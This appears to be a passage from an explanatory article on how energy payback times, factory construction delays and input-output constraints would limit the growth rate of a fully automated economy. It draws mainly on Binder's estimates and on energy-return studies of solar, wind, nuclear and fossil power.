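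Binder's model allows for the objection that only new factories can shorten a queue and that they take years to build too. It includes construction time, but assumes robot crews that work round the clock and need no permits. Today's expansions are slower, though partly by choice. MarketBeat reports that by the end of 2027 GE Vernova will have installed about 80% of the equipment it needs to make 30 GW a year, and that new machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. Most of the extra machinery should therefore be working by the end of 2028, two years before the company plans to reach that rate. But the remaining 20% could include the equipment that is hardest to get.

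The time it takes to build transformer factories is a weak limit on growth, because the factories are cheap compared with what they produce. If a type of factory takes *L* years to build and its total capacity doubles every year, builders must always have 2^*L* − 1 times the operating capacity under construction. Transformer factories that take two years would need three times the operating capacity under construction. At Siemens Energy's price of €2 billion for one doubling, the company would need about €6 billion of construction under way, less than it plans to spend on new share buybacks.

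Electrical steel is harder to scale up. Plants take four years to build, so 15 times today's capacity would have to be under construction at once. Robot crews might build them faster. Manufacturers could also use ordinary steel in transformers and simpler blades in turbines, though both kinds of equipment would then waste more energy. Some buyers already lean toward that tradeoff. Siemens Energy told investors that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global.

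The objection is much stronger for the first few years. Binder's steady growth requires that someone started building each factory early enough, and nobody has done so for a sudden jump in demand. If electrical steel ran short, a new steel plant would take about four years to build and the first transformers made from its steel would take another year, so the shortage would not begin to ease until about five years after the decision to build. An automated economy that appeared in 2027 would start with the foundries, steel plants and order backlogs of that year, which would limit how fast it could add gas and grid equipment until new plants opened.

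## Energy payback: how much of its output an energy industry must spend on growing

Power plants take energy to build. Coal and gas can supply that energy as long as solar or nuclear power provides only a small share of the world's energy. But a source that provides most of the world's energy has to power its own expansion, which limits how fast it can grow even if factories, labour and permits are plentiful.

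### The payback limit

A power plant's embodied energy is all the energy used to make and install it, starting from raw materials. Its energy payback time, *T*, is how long it must run to deliver that much energy.

Suppose a fleet of solar farms delivers an average power *P*, and its owners spend a share *f* of the output on building more. Each new watt of average power costs *T* watt-years, so the owners add *fP*/*T* of power a year. If nothing wore out, the fleet would grow at

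*g* = *f*/*T*.

Now suppose each farm lasts *L* years. The fleet then consists of everything that builders added in the past *L* years. If additions have been growing steadily at a rate *g* and are now *A* a year, the fleet's power is *P* = *A* × (1 − e^(−*gL*))/*g*. The new farms cost *TA*, which can't exceed *fP*, so

*g* / (1 − e^(−*gL*)) ≤ *f*/*T*.

As *g* approaches zero, the left side approaches 1/*L*, and the condition becomes *L*/*T* ≥ 1/*f*. The ratio *L*/*T* is the energy return on investment (EROI) of a plant that needs almost no energy after construction. A fleet that uses a tenth of its output to replace old plants needs an EROI of at least 10 to avoid shrinking.

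The table gives the limits for plants that last 25 years.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth limit, *T* = 1 year | Doubling time | Growth limit, *T* = 3 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% a year | 8.3 months | 33% a year | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 years | 16% | 4.2 years |
| 25% | 25% | 2.8 years | 7% | 10 years |
| 10% | 9% | 7.8 years | fleet shrinks | – |
| 5% | 2% | 37 years | fleet shrinks | – |

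The top row is an upper limit that no real economy could reach, because it leaves no energy for making robots, chips or anything else. The formula also assumes that a plant starts running as soon as builders have used the energy needed to build it.

An energy industry supplies the most surplus energy for other uses when it grows more slowly than the ceiling rate. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy payback for energy systems ensembles during growth*, distinguish a critical growth rate from an optimum rate that yields the most net energy. In a simplified version that ignores retirements, with growth rate *g* and payback time *T*, the surplus power after *τ* years is proportional to e^(*gτ*) × (1 − *gT*), which is largest when *g* = 1/*T* − 1/*τ*. If the payback time is one year, maximizing surplus power in ten years' time would mean reinvesting 90% of output until then.

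Researchers disagree about the minimum EROI a society needs. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (2025), the economist Derek Lemoine lists estimates from 1.1 to 15. By the formula above, a society with an EROI of 1.1 would use 91% of its energy to maintain its energy supply, and one with an EROI of 15 would use 7%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much energy a society needs for everything else.

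### Why a long life adds little to fast growth

EROI gives a watt-hour delivered in 25 years the same weight as one delivered tomorrow. But a growing fleet can use tomorrow's watt-hour to build panels, whose output can then be used to build more. In a fleet growing at *g*, energy delivered after *t* years is worth only e^(−*gt*) as much as energy delivered now. The discounted return over a plant's life is therefore (1 − e^(−*gL*))/(*gT*), and the growth condition requires it to be at least 1/*f*.

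A solar panel with an energy payback time of one year and a life of 25 years has an energy return on investment (EROI) of 25. If the fleet doubles every year and the panel's output is discounted at that growth rate, the return is only 1.4, and output after the tenth year contributes about a thousandth of that return.

A comparison of two invented plants shows how far the measures can diverge.

| | Short-lived panel | Long-lived plant |
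|---|---|---|
| Payback time | 6 months | 2 years |
| Life | 1 year | 60 years |
| EROI | 2 | 30 |
| Growth limit, all output reinvested | 159% a year | 50% a year |
| Growth limit, 10% reinvested | fleet shrinks | 4.7% a year |

The short-lived panel would be useless in today's economy, which uses only a small part of its energy to build new energy supply. If an economy used all of its energy that way, capacity built from these panels could grow three times as fast as capacity built from the other plant. Designers who cared only about growth speed would therefore accept flimsier panels. Binder's thin-film design, built to last a single year, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

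### Delivered electricity and primary-energy equivalent

Most published payback times for solar panels use primary-energy equivalents. Analysts count each kilowatt-hour of electricity used in a panel factory as the roughly three kilowatt-hours of fuel that power stations burn to make it. They convert the panel's output the same way, counting it as the fuel that power stations no longer need to burn.

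Under the delivered-electricity convention, analysts still count the inputs as primary energy but count only the panel's electricity as output. If power stations turn 35% of their fuel's energy into electricity, switching to this convention raises the same panel's payback time from 1 year to 2.9 years and lowers its EROI from 25 to about 9.

Neither convention quite fits an economy that runs on solar power. Its factories would use solar electricity directly, so a kilowatt-hour of input would cost a kilowatt-hour of output. Let *a* be the share of a panel's embodied primary energy that power stations use to make electricity, and *η* their efficiency. If electric heat replaces the remaining fuel one for one, the payback time is

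*T*(solar economy) = *T*(primary equivalent) × (*a* + (1 − *a*)/*η*).

If factories already used only electricity, *a* would be 1 and the primary-equivalent figure would be right. With *a* at 70%, a plausible guess for silicon panels, and *η* at 35%, a payback time of one year becomes 1.6 years. Binder's input-output calculation for an electrified US economy gives a similar figure. With a payback time of 1.6 years, solar power could double no faster than every 13 months, even if all of its output went into new solar farms.

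### Estimates for solar, wind, nuclear, gas and coal

In its *Photovoltaics Report*, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE puts the energy payback time of silicon rooftop systems at about 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. The IEA's photovoltaic research programme, IEA PVPS, also estimates about a year for a rooftop system in Europe. Both estimates use primary-energy equivalents.

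In a 2013 paper in the journal *Energy*, Daniel Weissbach and colleagues compared the main kinds of power plant, counting the electricity each delivers as its output. Their results appear beside estimates from other studies.

| Plant | Payback time, Weissbach | EROI, Weissbach | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, Germany | 6 years | 4 | EROI 7–10 |
| Wind turbines | 1.2 years | 16 | payback 6–12 months, EROI about 20 |
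| Nuclear | 2 months | 75 | payback 6.5 years, EROI about 5 |
| Gas | 9 days | 28 | EROI about 11 |
| Coal | 2 months | 30 | EROI about 9 |

The other solar figure comes from a 2017 study of Swiss conditions by Marco Raugei and colleagues. Turbine manufacturers publish the wind payback times, and the wind EROI is the average for working turbines in a 2010 review by Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues. The nuclear figures come from Manfred Lenzen's 2008 review. The gas and coal values that Lemoine uses, 10.65 and 8.95, are averages from a 2022 study by Aljoša Slameršak and colleagues.

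For plants that burn fuel, EROI and payback time measure quite different energy inputs. A gas plant contains little steel relative to its power, so within days it produces as much energy as was used to build it. Most of the energy invested in it goes to extracting and transporting gas throughout its life. This reduces the share of output available for reinvestment but doesn't lengthen the plant's payback time. The nine-day figure is too low for a growing gas industry, which must also build wells and pipelines.

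Estimates for fossil fuels also depend on where analysts measure the energy. Paul Brockway and colleagues calculated in 2019 that fossil fuels return about 29 units of energy per unit invested when measured as they leave the ground, but only about 6 as finished fuels and about 3 as electricity. Comparing solar electricity with oil at the wellhead therefore makes solar look much worse than it is.

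The gap between the nuclear estimates comes partly from enrichment. *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) gives 2,400–3,000 kWh per unit of enrichment work for gaseous diffusion, the method the United States then used, and 40–100 kWh for centrifuges. A large reactor's first core needs roughly 250,000 units. Enriching that fuel would use about a month of the reactor's output with diffusion, or about a day of it with centrifuges. The diffusion plants have since closed, so the lower estimates of nuclear power's EROI are out of date.

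Lenzen's payback time also includes fuel for the reactor's whole life, most of which the operator doesn't need before start-up. Pearce estimates that a 1.1 GW plant needs 36,000 tonnes of steel and 480,000 tonnes of concrete. In less than three weeks, the plant would generate as much energy as it typically takes to make these materials. Machinery and site work would add to this, but construction time limits the growth of nuclear power far more than energy payback does.

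### Industries that outgrow their payback

Pearce calculated that nuclear output would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050, a 54-fold increase, to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. He warned that such growth would have a "cannibalistic effect", in which existing reactors supply energy to build new ones. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) also discusses this effect and refers to the inverse of the payback time, which is the growth limit when *f* is 1.

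The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the payback time. A fleet growing 10.5% a year would spend about 65% of its output on growth if its payback time were 6.5 years, but less than 2% if it were two months. Cannibalism was a reasonable worry when reactors relied on diffusion plants to enrich uranium, but it is a minor one for a fleet that uses centrifuges.

The solar industry once grew too fast to produce net energy. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford compared the electricity from all the world's panels with the energy used to build new ones. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, reported that they found the industry had run an energy deficit since 2000. Around 2008 it consumed 75% more energy than it produced. If solar capacity was then growing at a continuous rate of about 50% a year, this implies a payback time of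 around three and a half years.

The industry could run this deficit because other power stations, many of them coal-fired, supplied the difference. Dale and Benson estimated that solar probably became a net producer in 2012 and would make up its accumulated energy deficit between 2015 and 2020. Slides from the MIT Energy Initiative's *Making Good Energy Choices* (2016) give 2012–2014 for breaking even and 2015–2017 for making up the accumulated deficit.

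Panels took less and less energy to make, because manufacturers cut thinner wafers, used less highly refined silicon and wasted less of it. But making solar power cheaper doesn't always reduce its embodied energy. According to Golden, installation, permits and equipment other than the panels made up a third of a solar system's cost but only 13% of its energy inputs. Robots that halved installation costs would barely change the energy payback time.

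Solar panels have almost certainly generated more energy than it took to build them. The world had about 100 GW of panels at the end of 2012, and building them would have taken around 450 TWh even with a payback time of four years. In 2020 alone, panels generated about 850 TWh, far more than the energy needed to build both that year's new panels and all those in place at the end of 2012.

The industry remained a net producer of energy in 2025, even though it added a record 664 GW. A gigawatt of panels generates about 1.1 TWh a year, so the energy needed for that growth depends on the payback time as follows.

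| Payback time assumed | Energy to build the 2025 additions | Share of solar generation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (primary equivalent) | 730 TWh | 26% |
| 1.6 years (solar-powered economy) | 1,170 TWh | 42% |
| 2.9 years (delivered electricity) | 2,120 TWh | 76% |

Dale and Benson had projected that solar could supply about 10% of the world's electricity by 2020. They expected expansion to consume around 9% of world electricity then if payback times stayed the same, or less than 2% if they kept falling. Solar's share reached nearly 9% only in 2025. At the two lower payback times in the table, expansion that year consumed energy equal to 2% to 4% of world electricity, so most of the improvement they hoped for happened.

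An automated economy could likewise use fossil fuels to build its first solar farms faster than solar power alone would allow. Once solar supplied most of its energy, no other source would be large enough to cover a deficit.

### What counts as an energy cost

Some researchers argue that ordinary payback calculations leave out much of what solar power needs. Weissbach and colleagues added storage and spare capacity, which cut their EROI for German solar from 4 to 1.6. They considered an EROI of 7 the minimum for a modern economy. Raugei replied that Weissbach's team had used outdated solar data and methods that made the technologies hard to compare.

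Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk went further in *Energy Policy* in 2016, concluding that solar panels in Switzerland and Germany never repay the energy invested in them. Their figures are per square metre of panel.

| Item | Energy |
|---|---|
| Making and installing the system | 1,300 kWh |
| Labour | 505 kWh |
| Capital costs | 420 kWh |
| Storage and grid integration | 349 kWh |
| Faulty equipment | 90 kWh |
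| **Total invested** | **2,664 kWh** |
| **Electricity delivered in 25 years** | **2,203 kWh** |

The resulting EROI is 0.8. Raugei and more than twenty co-authors replied in the same journal that the calculation contained errors and used inconsistent methods. They estimated an EROI about ten times higher.

Raugei's side has the better evidence. The panels installed in 2025 covered roughly 3.3 billion square metres. At Ferroni and Hopkirk's figure of 1,300 kWh per square metre, making and installing them would have taken 4,300 TWh, more than 40% of China's electricity generation. Polysilicon production, one of the most energy-intensive steps, used only about 80 TWh for those panels. Ferroni and Hopkirk were describing older panels, but improvements since 2016 can't explain a gap that large.

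Their labour and capital entries, which convert wages and financing costs into energy using the wider economy's average energy use, would also mostly disappear in an automated economy. Robots don't spend wages, and interest payments don't use physical resources. The labour entry would instead be the electricity that robots use plus the energy needed to build them. Ten hours of work by a 1 kW robot would use 10 kWh of electricity.

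The calculation should include storage if factories run on solar power at night. Making a lithium-ion battery takes very roughly 300 kWh of primary energy per kilowatt-hour of capacity, so enough batteries to shift half of a panel's daily output would add about two months to its primary-equivalent payback time. Weissbach's allowance for storage is much larger because it covers long periods of little sun in Germany.

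Estimates for nuclear power have the same boundary problem. Pearce cites estimates of its life-cycle emissions ranging from 16 to 55 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The low figure comes mainly from studies that add up known processes, and the high one mostly from economic input-output analysis, which also captures purchases further back in the supply chain. For the same reason, life-cycle studies of solar panels that count only the main processes probably underestimate payback times somewhat.

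Jarvis's *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society* treats the whole world as one energy system, so it doesn't have to choose a boundary. World energy use has grown by about 2.5% a year in the long run, which Jarvis links to a return of 2 units per unit invested, with a time constant of 40 years. The surplus of one unit, spread over 40 years, gives 2.5% a year. People consume most of the energy in this economy, so its growth rate doesn't show how fast an economy that reinvested nearly all its energy could grow.

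### When scarce energy prevents growth

The payback limit leaves out labour and machinery. Lemoine includes them in a growth model without technological progress, in which people make solar panels from energy, labour and capital. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily energy can replace the other inputs. The model has four main outcomes for solar:

- **If *σ* is 1**, energy supply grows as fast as the population and output per person stays constant.
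- **If *σ* is below 1 and panels deliver too little energy**, keeping output per person constant would take more energy for making panels than the whole economy produces. No balanced growth path exists, and output per person declines. Lemoine calls this "energy-scarce degrowth".
- **If *σ* is above 1 and panels deliver enough energy**, energy gradually replaces labour and capital in panel-making, and energy per person grows without limit.
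- **If robots make both panels and more robots**, energy per person can grow without limit even when *σ* is 1, provided that panels and robots are productive enough.

In the third case, Lemoine's equation for energy supply reduces to *g* = *f*/*T* − *λ*, where *λ* is the share of panels that wears out each year. This is the payback limit with a different assumption about panel retirement. But people would have to make the panels using energy and almost no machinery, which is hard to imagine. Production by robots is more realistic and closer to an automated economy.

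Even very fast growth in energy supply would raise output only slowly in Lemoine's model, because people still make the final goods. With his values for the importance of labour, capital and energy, output per person grows one-fifteenth as fast as energy per person, so if energy per person doubled every year, output per person would rise by about 5% a year. Robots that also made the final goods would remove this constraint.

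Lemoine's simulated growth rates are less informative than the model's structure. To produce energy-fuelled growth, he sets the productivity of panels at twice the required threshold instead of using a measured value. He also defines EROI as 1 plus the ratio of the yearly increase in energy supply to the energy spent on expansion, not as the lifetime ratio *L*/*T*. Yet he sets it at 7.75 for solar, an estimate from the literature on lifetime returns. With the population growing at 1% a year, this implies that the economy spends only 0.15% of its energy on panels. If 7.75 were the lifetime EROI, the economy would have to spend at least 13% just to maintain the fleet.

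In the model, energy scarcity rules out balanced growth if solar power's energy payback time is too long. If energy and other inputs can't replace each other at all, the threshold is 1/(*λ* + *n*), where *λ* is the share of panels that wear out each year and *n* is population growth. With 4% of panels wearing out each year and the population growing at 1%, the threshold is 20 years. Ferroni and Hopkirk's figures imply a payback time of about 30 years, which would make degrowth unavoidable without better technology. Current estimates of one to three years are far below the threshold.

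## How fast an automated economy could add energy with today's production methods

Energy payback would limit growth even if machines cost nothing. Power plants also need factories, which need steel, tools and power. Binder's calculations for the US economy include all of these requirements. With today's production methods, an automated economy could double its energy supply about every 1.2 years while burning fossil fuels, or closer to every two years using solar power and batteries.

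### Balanced growth with two industries

In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it used all its output to expand. Suppose, for example, that an economy has one kind of machine, which can work in a power plant or a factory, and that nothing wears out. In a power plant, a machine generates 10 units of energy a year. In a factory, it uses 5 units of energy a year to make one new machine.

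The table shows what an economy with 100 machines could do.

| Machines in power plants | Machines in factories | Energy a year | New machines the energy allows | New machines the factories could make | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 200 | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| 33 | 67 | 333 | 67 | 67 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Too few power plants would leave factories idle, and too many would waste energy. Growth is fastest when a third of the machines generate power. Power generation and manufacturing can then both grow at 67% a year, doubling in about a year.

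Two equations give the same answer. Let *e* be the yearly output of energy and *m* the yearly output of machines. All the energy goes into making machines, so *e* = 5*m*. The economy needs 0.1 machines for each unit of yearly energy output and one machine for each new machine a year, or 0.1*e* + *m* in total. If that stock grows at a rate *g*, then

*m* = *g* × (0.1*e* + *m*) = *g* × 1.5*m*,

which makes *g* equal to 1/1.5, or 67%.

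The 1.5 years in this formula is the one year a factory machine needs to make a copy of itself plus the half year a machine in a power plant needs to generate the energy for that copy. Together, these times limit growth to 67% a year. The half-year energy payback alone would allow 200%, but the factories' copying time would limit growth to 100% even if generating the energy took no time.

The same reasoning works for hundreds of industries. Let *x* be a list of every industry's yearly output. Three tables describe production: *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, *B* the equipment and buildings it must own, and *D* the replacements it needs each year. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes to these uses:

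*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

The maximum balanced growth rate is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the example, that eigenvalue is 1.5. Every industry grows at the same rate in balanced growth, so energy supply grows as fast as the whole economy.

### What construction delays cost

The example assumed that new machines start work immediately. Suppose instead that an economy's capital *K* produces *kK* of new capital a year, but each addition takes *d* years to come into use. Capital then grows by the amount that the economy produced *d* years earlier:

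*K*′(*t*) = *k* × *K*(*t* − *d*).

In steady growth at a rate *g*, the capital stock *d* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*gd*). Therefore

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gd*).

*g* appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to solve it by trial and correction. The table gives the results for an economy that could grow at 80% a year if there were no delays, and for one with machines twice as productive.

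| Delay, *d* | Growth if *k* = 80% | Doubling time | Growth if *k* = 160% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% a year | 10 months | 160% a year | 5 months |
| 6 months | 59% | 1.2 years | 98% | 8 months |
| 1 year | 49% | 1.4 years | 75% | 11 months |
| 3 years | 31% | 2.2 years | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 24% | 2.9 years | 32% | 2.2 years |

Making machines twice as productive doubles the growth rate if there is no construction delay, but raises it by only a third if the delay is five years. An economy that depends on slow construction would therefore gain more from building faster than from making its machines more productive.

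The delay *d* is shorter than the construction time because builders use their materials gradually. If a factory takes a year to build, its materials are used, on average, about six months before it is finished. For a reactor that takes five years, the average is about two and a half years.

### Growth rates from US industrial data

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied von Neumann's method to 398 US industries, using 2017 government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He combined these with official estimates of the equipment and buildings that industries own and how quickly they lose value, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings. He added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, which private industry relies on.

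Two extra industries replace human labour. One makes $30,000 robot bodies, each able to work as many hours as about four people. The other sells computing from data centres to control the robots and do all office work. Binder estimates that, at today's wages, a robot would earn back its cost in six weeks and a server in about one week.

Growth also depends on how many hours factories run. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with plants working day and night but still stopping for maintenance. Binder calls this emergency utilization. In his most extreme case, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Each row of the table adds a limit to those in the rows above it.

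| Assumption | Usual hours | Emergency utilization | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% a year | 85% a year | 138% a year |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 51% | 70% | 120% |
| Average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for structures | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| Some output goes to consumption | 23% | 32% | 57% |

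With all output reinvested, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilization and in nine months if plants never stop. Binder expects a real automated economy to fall between these cases. The nine-month figure is optimistic because machines that never stop would wear out sooner. If wear depended on output instead of age, the free-labour rate would fall by about 9 percentage points for plants running 168 hours a week, but by only 2.5 at emergency utilization.

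The last row comes from a standard economic model of saving, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate is (*g*max − *ρ*)/*η*, where *g*max is the growth rate with full reinvestment, *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Binder's results correspond to a *ρ* of about 10% and an *η* of about 1.5. With these values, the doubling time at emergency utilization is 2.2 years.

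Longer delays would lower the rate more. If the delay for structures averaged two years, the 79% rate would fall to 49%, even with no delay for equipment. If robot crews finished factories in three to six months, as Binder thinks they could, the rate would fall only to about 70%.

The United States does not seem to be unusual. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data, and set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures were distorted. The other rates ranged from 39% a year in Germany to 68% in France, with the US at 54%. He left out China, which makes most of the world's solar panels, because he couldn't find reliable data.

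### Why solar power slows the whole economy

Energy has a larger effect on these growth rates than any other natural resource. If oil and gas producers needed ten times as much capital, the 79% rate would drop to 41%. The same increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would lower it to 77%.

In later work, Binder calculated a payback time for each industry. For steel, this is how long the industry must run to make all the steel needed to duplicate it, including the steel its suppliers use. He assumed robot labour and emergency utilization, and left out offices and other things only human workers need. In the solar version, electricity from solar farms replaces fuels throughout the economy.

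| Industry | Payback time with fossil fuels | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Lifting and conveying equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth of the whole economy** | **115% a year** | **48% a year** |

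With solar electricity, the 19-month payback time alone would cap growth at 64% a year, not far above the 48% that the whole economy achieves, so electricity generation is the main limit on the solar economy's growth.

Energy has the longest payback time in both economies, but in the fossil-fuel economy it is only one of many limits on growth. A 41-day payback would allow growth of 900% a year, eight times the actual maximum. An industry's payback time counts only its own product. An oil well can return the oil used to build it within weeks, but other industries must supply the drilling rigs and pipes, and those industries need machines of their own.

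Binder tested this by making energy free in the fossil-fuel model. Growth rose from 115% to only about 150% a year, because the economy still had to expand its machine shops and steel mills. Compared with free energy, fossil energy reduces growth by about a quarter and solar energy by about two-thirds.

The formula from the two-industry example comes close to the solar result. If energy were free, the economy would grow 150% a year, which means the machines would take 0.67 years to copy themselves. Adding the solar payback time of 1.57 years gives 2.2 years, or growth of 45% a year. The full calculation, with hundreds of industries, gives 48%.

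*The AI Industrial Explosion* also contains an earlier comparison, in which one source at a time supplies all electricity. The comparison includes offices and uses official US projections of power plant and battery costs. These are the growth rates at emergency utilization, before Binder's adjustment for delays.

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
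| Solar without storage | 61% a year | 68% a year | 74% a year |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Wind | 57% | 65% | 67% |
| Nuclear | 48% | 50% | 51% |

Batteries lower the solar growth rate by about 24 percentage points. Four hours of storage is also too little to keep factories running all night, as Binder has acknowledged.

Another assumption probably makes all these rates too high. The model replaces three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, so electricity demand rises by only 42%. That ratio is reasonable for vehicles, because electric motors waste far less energy than engines. But a cement kiln or steel furnace needs nearly as much energy from electricity as from gas, and an economy built for growth would have many kilns and furnaces.

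The two solar calculations are hard to reconcile. Without storage, solar allows growth of 61% to 74% a year in the earlier calculation but only 48% in the later one, even though the later one assumes an economy with no offices to build. They must make different assumptions about panels or about replacing fuel. Any single figure for solar growth could therefore be wrong by a third or more.

The headline rate of 59% a year also allows too little for replacing fossil fuels. Binder doubled the capital he assumed mines and wells need, to cover both poorer deposits and a switch to renewable power, and this lowered growth from 79% to 70%. His own model of solar power with batteries lowers growth to 45%. The delays that reduce growth from 70% to 59% would reduce it from 45% to about 40%, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Binder's essay for general readers likewise puts the doubling time of an electrified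 economy closer to two years than one.

A nuclear economy would grow at about 44% a year with the same delays. But reactors take much longer to build than factories. If all capital were delayed as long as the materials in a five-year reactor project, growth would be 26% a year. Only the reactors would be delayed that long, so growth would be between 26% and 44% a year.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

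Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so an automated economy would choose different ones. Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8% of the current wage. An economy that doubles every year also has much better uses for its steel than machines built to last thirty years.

He considered four changes that need no new technology:

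- **Removing what only people need.** A mining company would no longer need head offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department.
- **Managing every plant better.** The best tenth of US factories produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory in their industry. Binder assumed that AI could close about a third of the gap.
- **Building less durable equipment.** Lighter machines wear out sooner but tie up less material.
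- **Using more labour.** Robots can do by hand some of what companies now do with specialised machinery.

Binder then looked at older production methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a good trade-off when labour is nearly free. For 97 types of goods that he could compare across decades, he used a computer to choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The results below assume that robot crews shorten construction delays and that permits don't hold up the work.

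| Production methods | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 68% |
| 2017 methods without what only people need | 88% |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 128–141% |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without what only people need | 112% |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with every change except more labour | 169–184% |

The last row leaves out the change to more labour because the older methods already include it. Binder's central estimate is 100% to 200% a year, which would double output every four to eight months.

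The 88% and 112% results have the best support, because an automated mine needs no head office and goods such as steel and electricity have changed little since 1947. The higher results depend on how much lighter equipment could be. For this, Binder used limits that the AI model Claude had estimated for each kind of equipment. He considers the individual values rough, and no engineering tests support them.

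These rates all assume mostly fossil energy. A solar economy would still be limited to 64% a year, however light its other machines were. It could reach 100% a year only if panels took much less energy to make. Some older methods might slow growth further, because steel mills of the 1940s used far more fuel per tonne than modern ones.

### Other estimates of growth under full automation

Binder notes that several other studies of full automation also found doubling times of about a year. Their agreement supports the claim that an economy can grow very fast once machines can make machines, but it is weak evidence about energy because these studies do not model the energy industry in comparable detail.

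Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) extends a standard growth model to include computers that can do human jobs. Growth in the model becomes at least ten times faster because the economy can build workers as easily as other equipment. The model has no separate energy industry, so it implicitly assumes that power supply expands along with the rest of the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of advanced AI, similarly conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

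The GATE model, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, simulates investment in computing. More computing lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing. The model doesn't treat power plants as a separate industry either. It represents supply bottlenecks of every kind by making very rapid investment expensive, so it can't show whether power or chips would run short first.

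Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), come closest to addressing Binder's question. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and ask how fast the number of robots could double, both at the start and as robots approach the limit of what the Earth can support. Unlike Binder, who holds production methods fixed, they let robots improve. But a doubling time for robots does not show whether the power supply could double as fast. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods.

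### Chips as the real bottleneck

Some readers of Binder's work think advanced chips would limit growth before energy did. Chip factories are among the most complex in the world, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. More spending might not double output in a year if each supplier depends on other specialists who also need years to expand.

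Binder replied that chips make up too small a part of the economy to matter much. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output and robot-making for 1.4%. Such a small industry could start building many factories early, so that enough were always close to completion. He also said he hadn't studied chips in detail and that one of his broader industries could hide a bottleneck.

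The reply depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In the tables in Binder's essay, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers growth from 79% to 46% a year at emergency utilization, although the essay says such an increase would make no significant difference. Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power of a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so the cost could rise more than tenfold. Simpler chips would be easier to mass-produce, but they use more electricity per calculation, which would shift part of the problem back to energy.

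### Dollar figures and fixed recipes

The input-output tables record dollars instead of tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but the calculated growth rate stays the same if the price of a good changes by the same proportion for every buyer. If the price of steel doubled, for example, the tables would show twice as many dollars of steel sold and twice as many bought. So although prices would change completely in an automated economy, this matters less than it seems.

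The method goes wrong when buyers pay different prices for the same product. In 2017, American factories paid about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity and households about 13, so a dollar spent by a steel mill bought much more electricity than the average dollar spent on it. An economy made up mostly of heavy industry would therefore need more electricity than the dollar figures imply, perhaps as much as 50% more. Factories pay less partly because they need fewer local power lines, so the effect on growth would be smaller.

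A related worry is that the calculation assumes fixed production recipes, in which doubling the inputs always doubles the output. Fixed recipes have worked well over short periods. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis, used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a few per cent. But he was forecasting for an ordinary economy, whereas in Binder's fastest-growing economy machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%.

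Binder regards fixed production methods as a cautious assumption, since companies would switch to better ones as prices changed. The assumption is cautious about methods but not about sites, because the best places for solar farms, ports and factories are limited, and later ones would need longer roads and power lines. In his model, only mines and wells become more expensive as they expand.

### Tasks that resist automation

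The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that "weak links" will keep growth modest for decades. If production needs many tasks and more of one can't make up for too little of another, the slowest task limits output. Machines may do most of the work almost for free, but people must still do the rest, and the number of people and the speed at which they work hardly change.

Binder answers that people freed from automated work can take over the tasks that remain. If machines can do 19 tasks out of 20, the whole workforce can concentrate on the last one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years per doubling. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining task by then.

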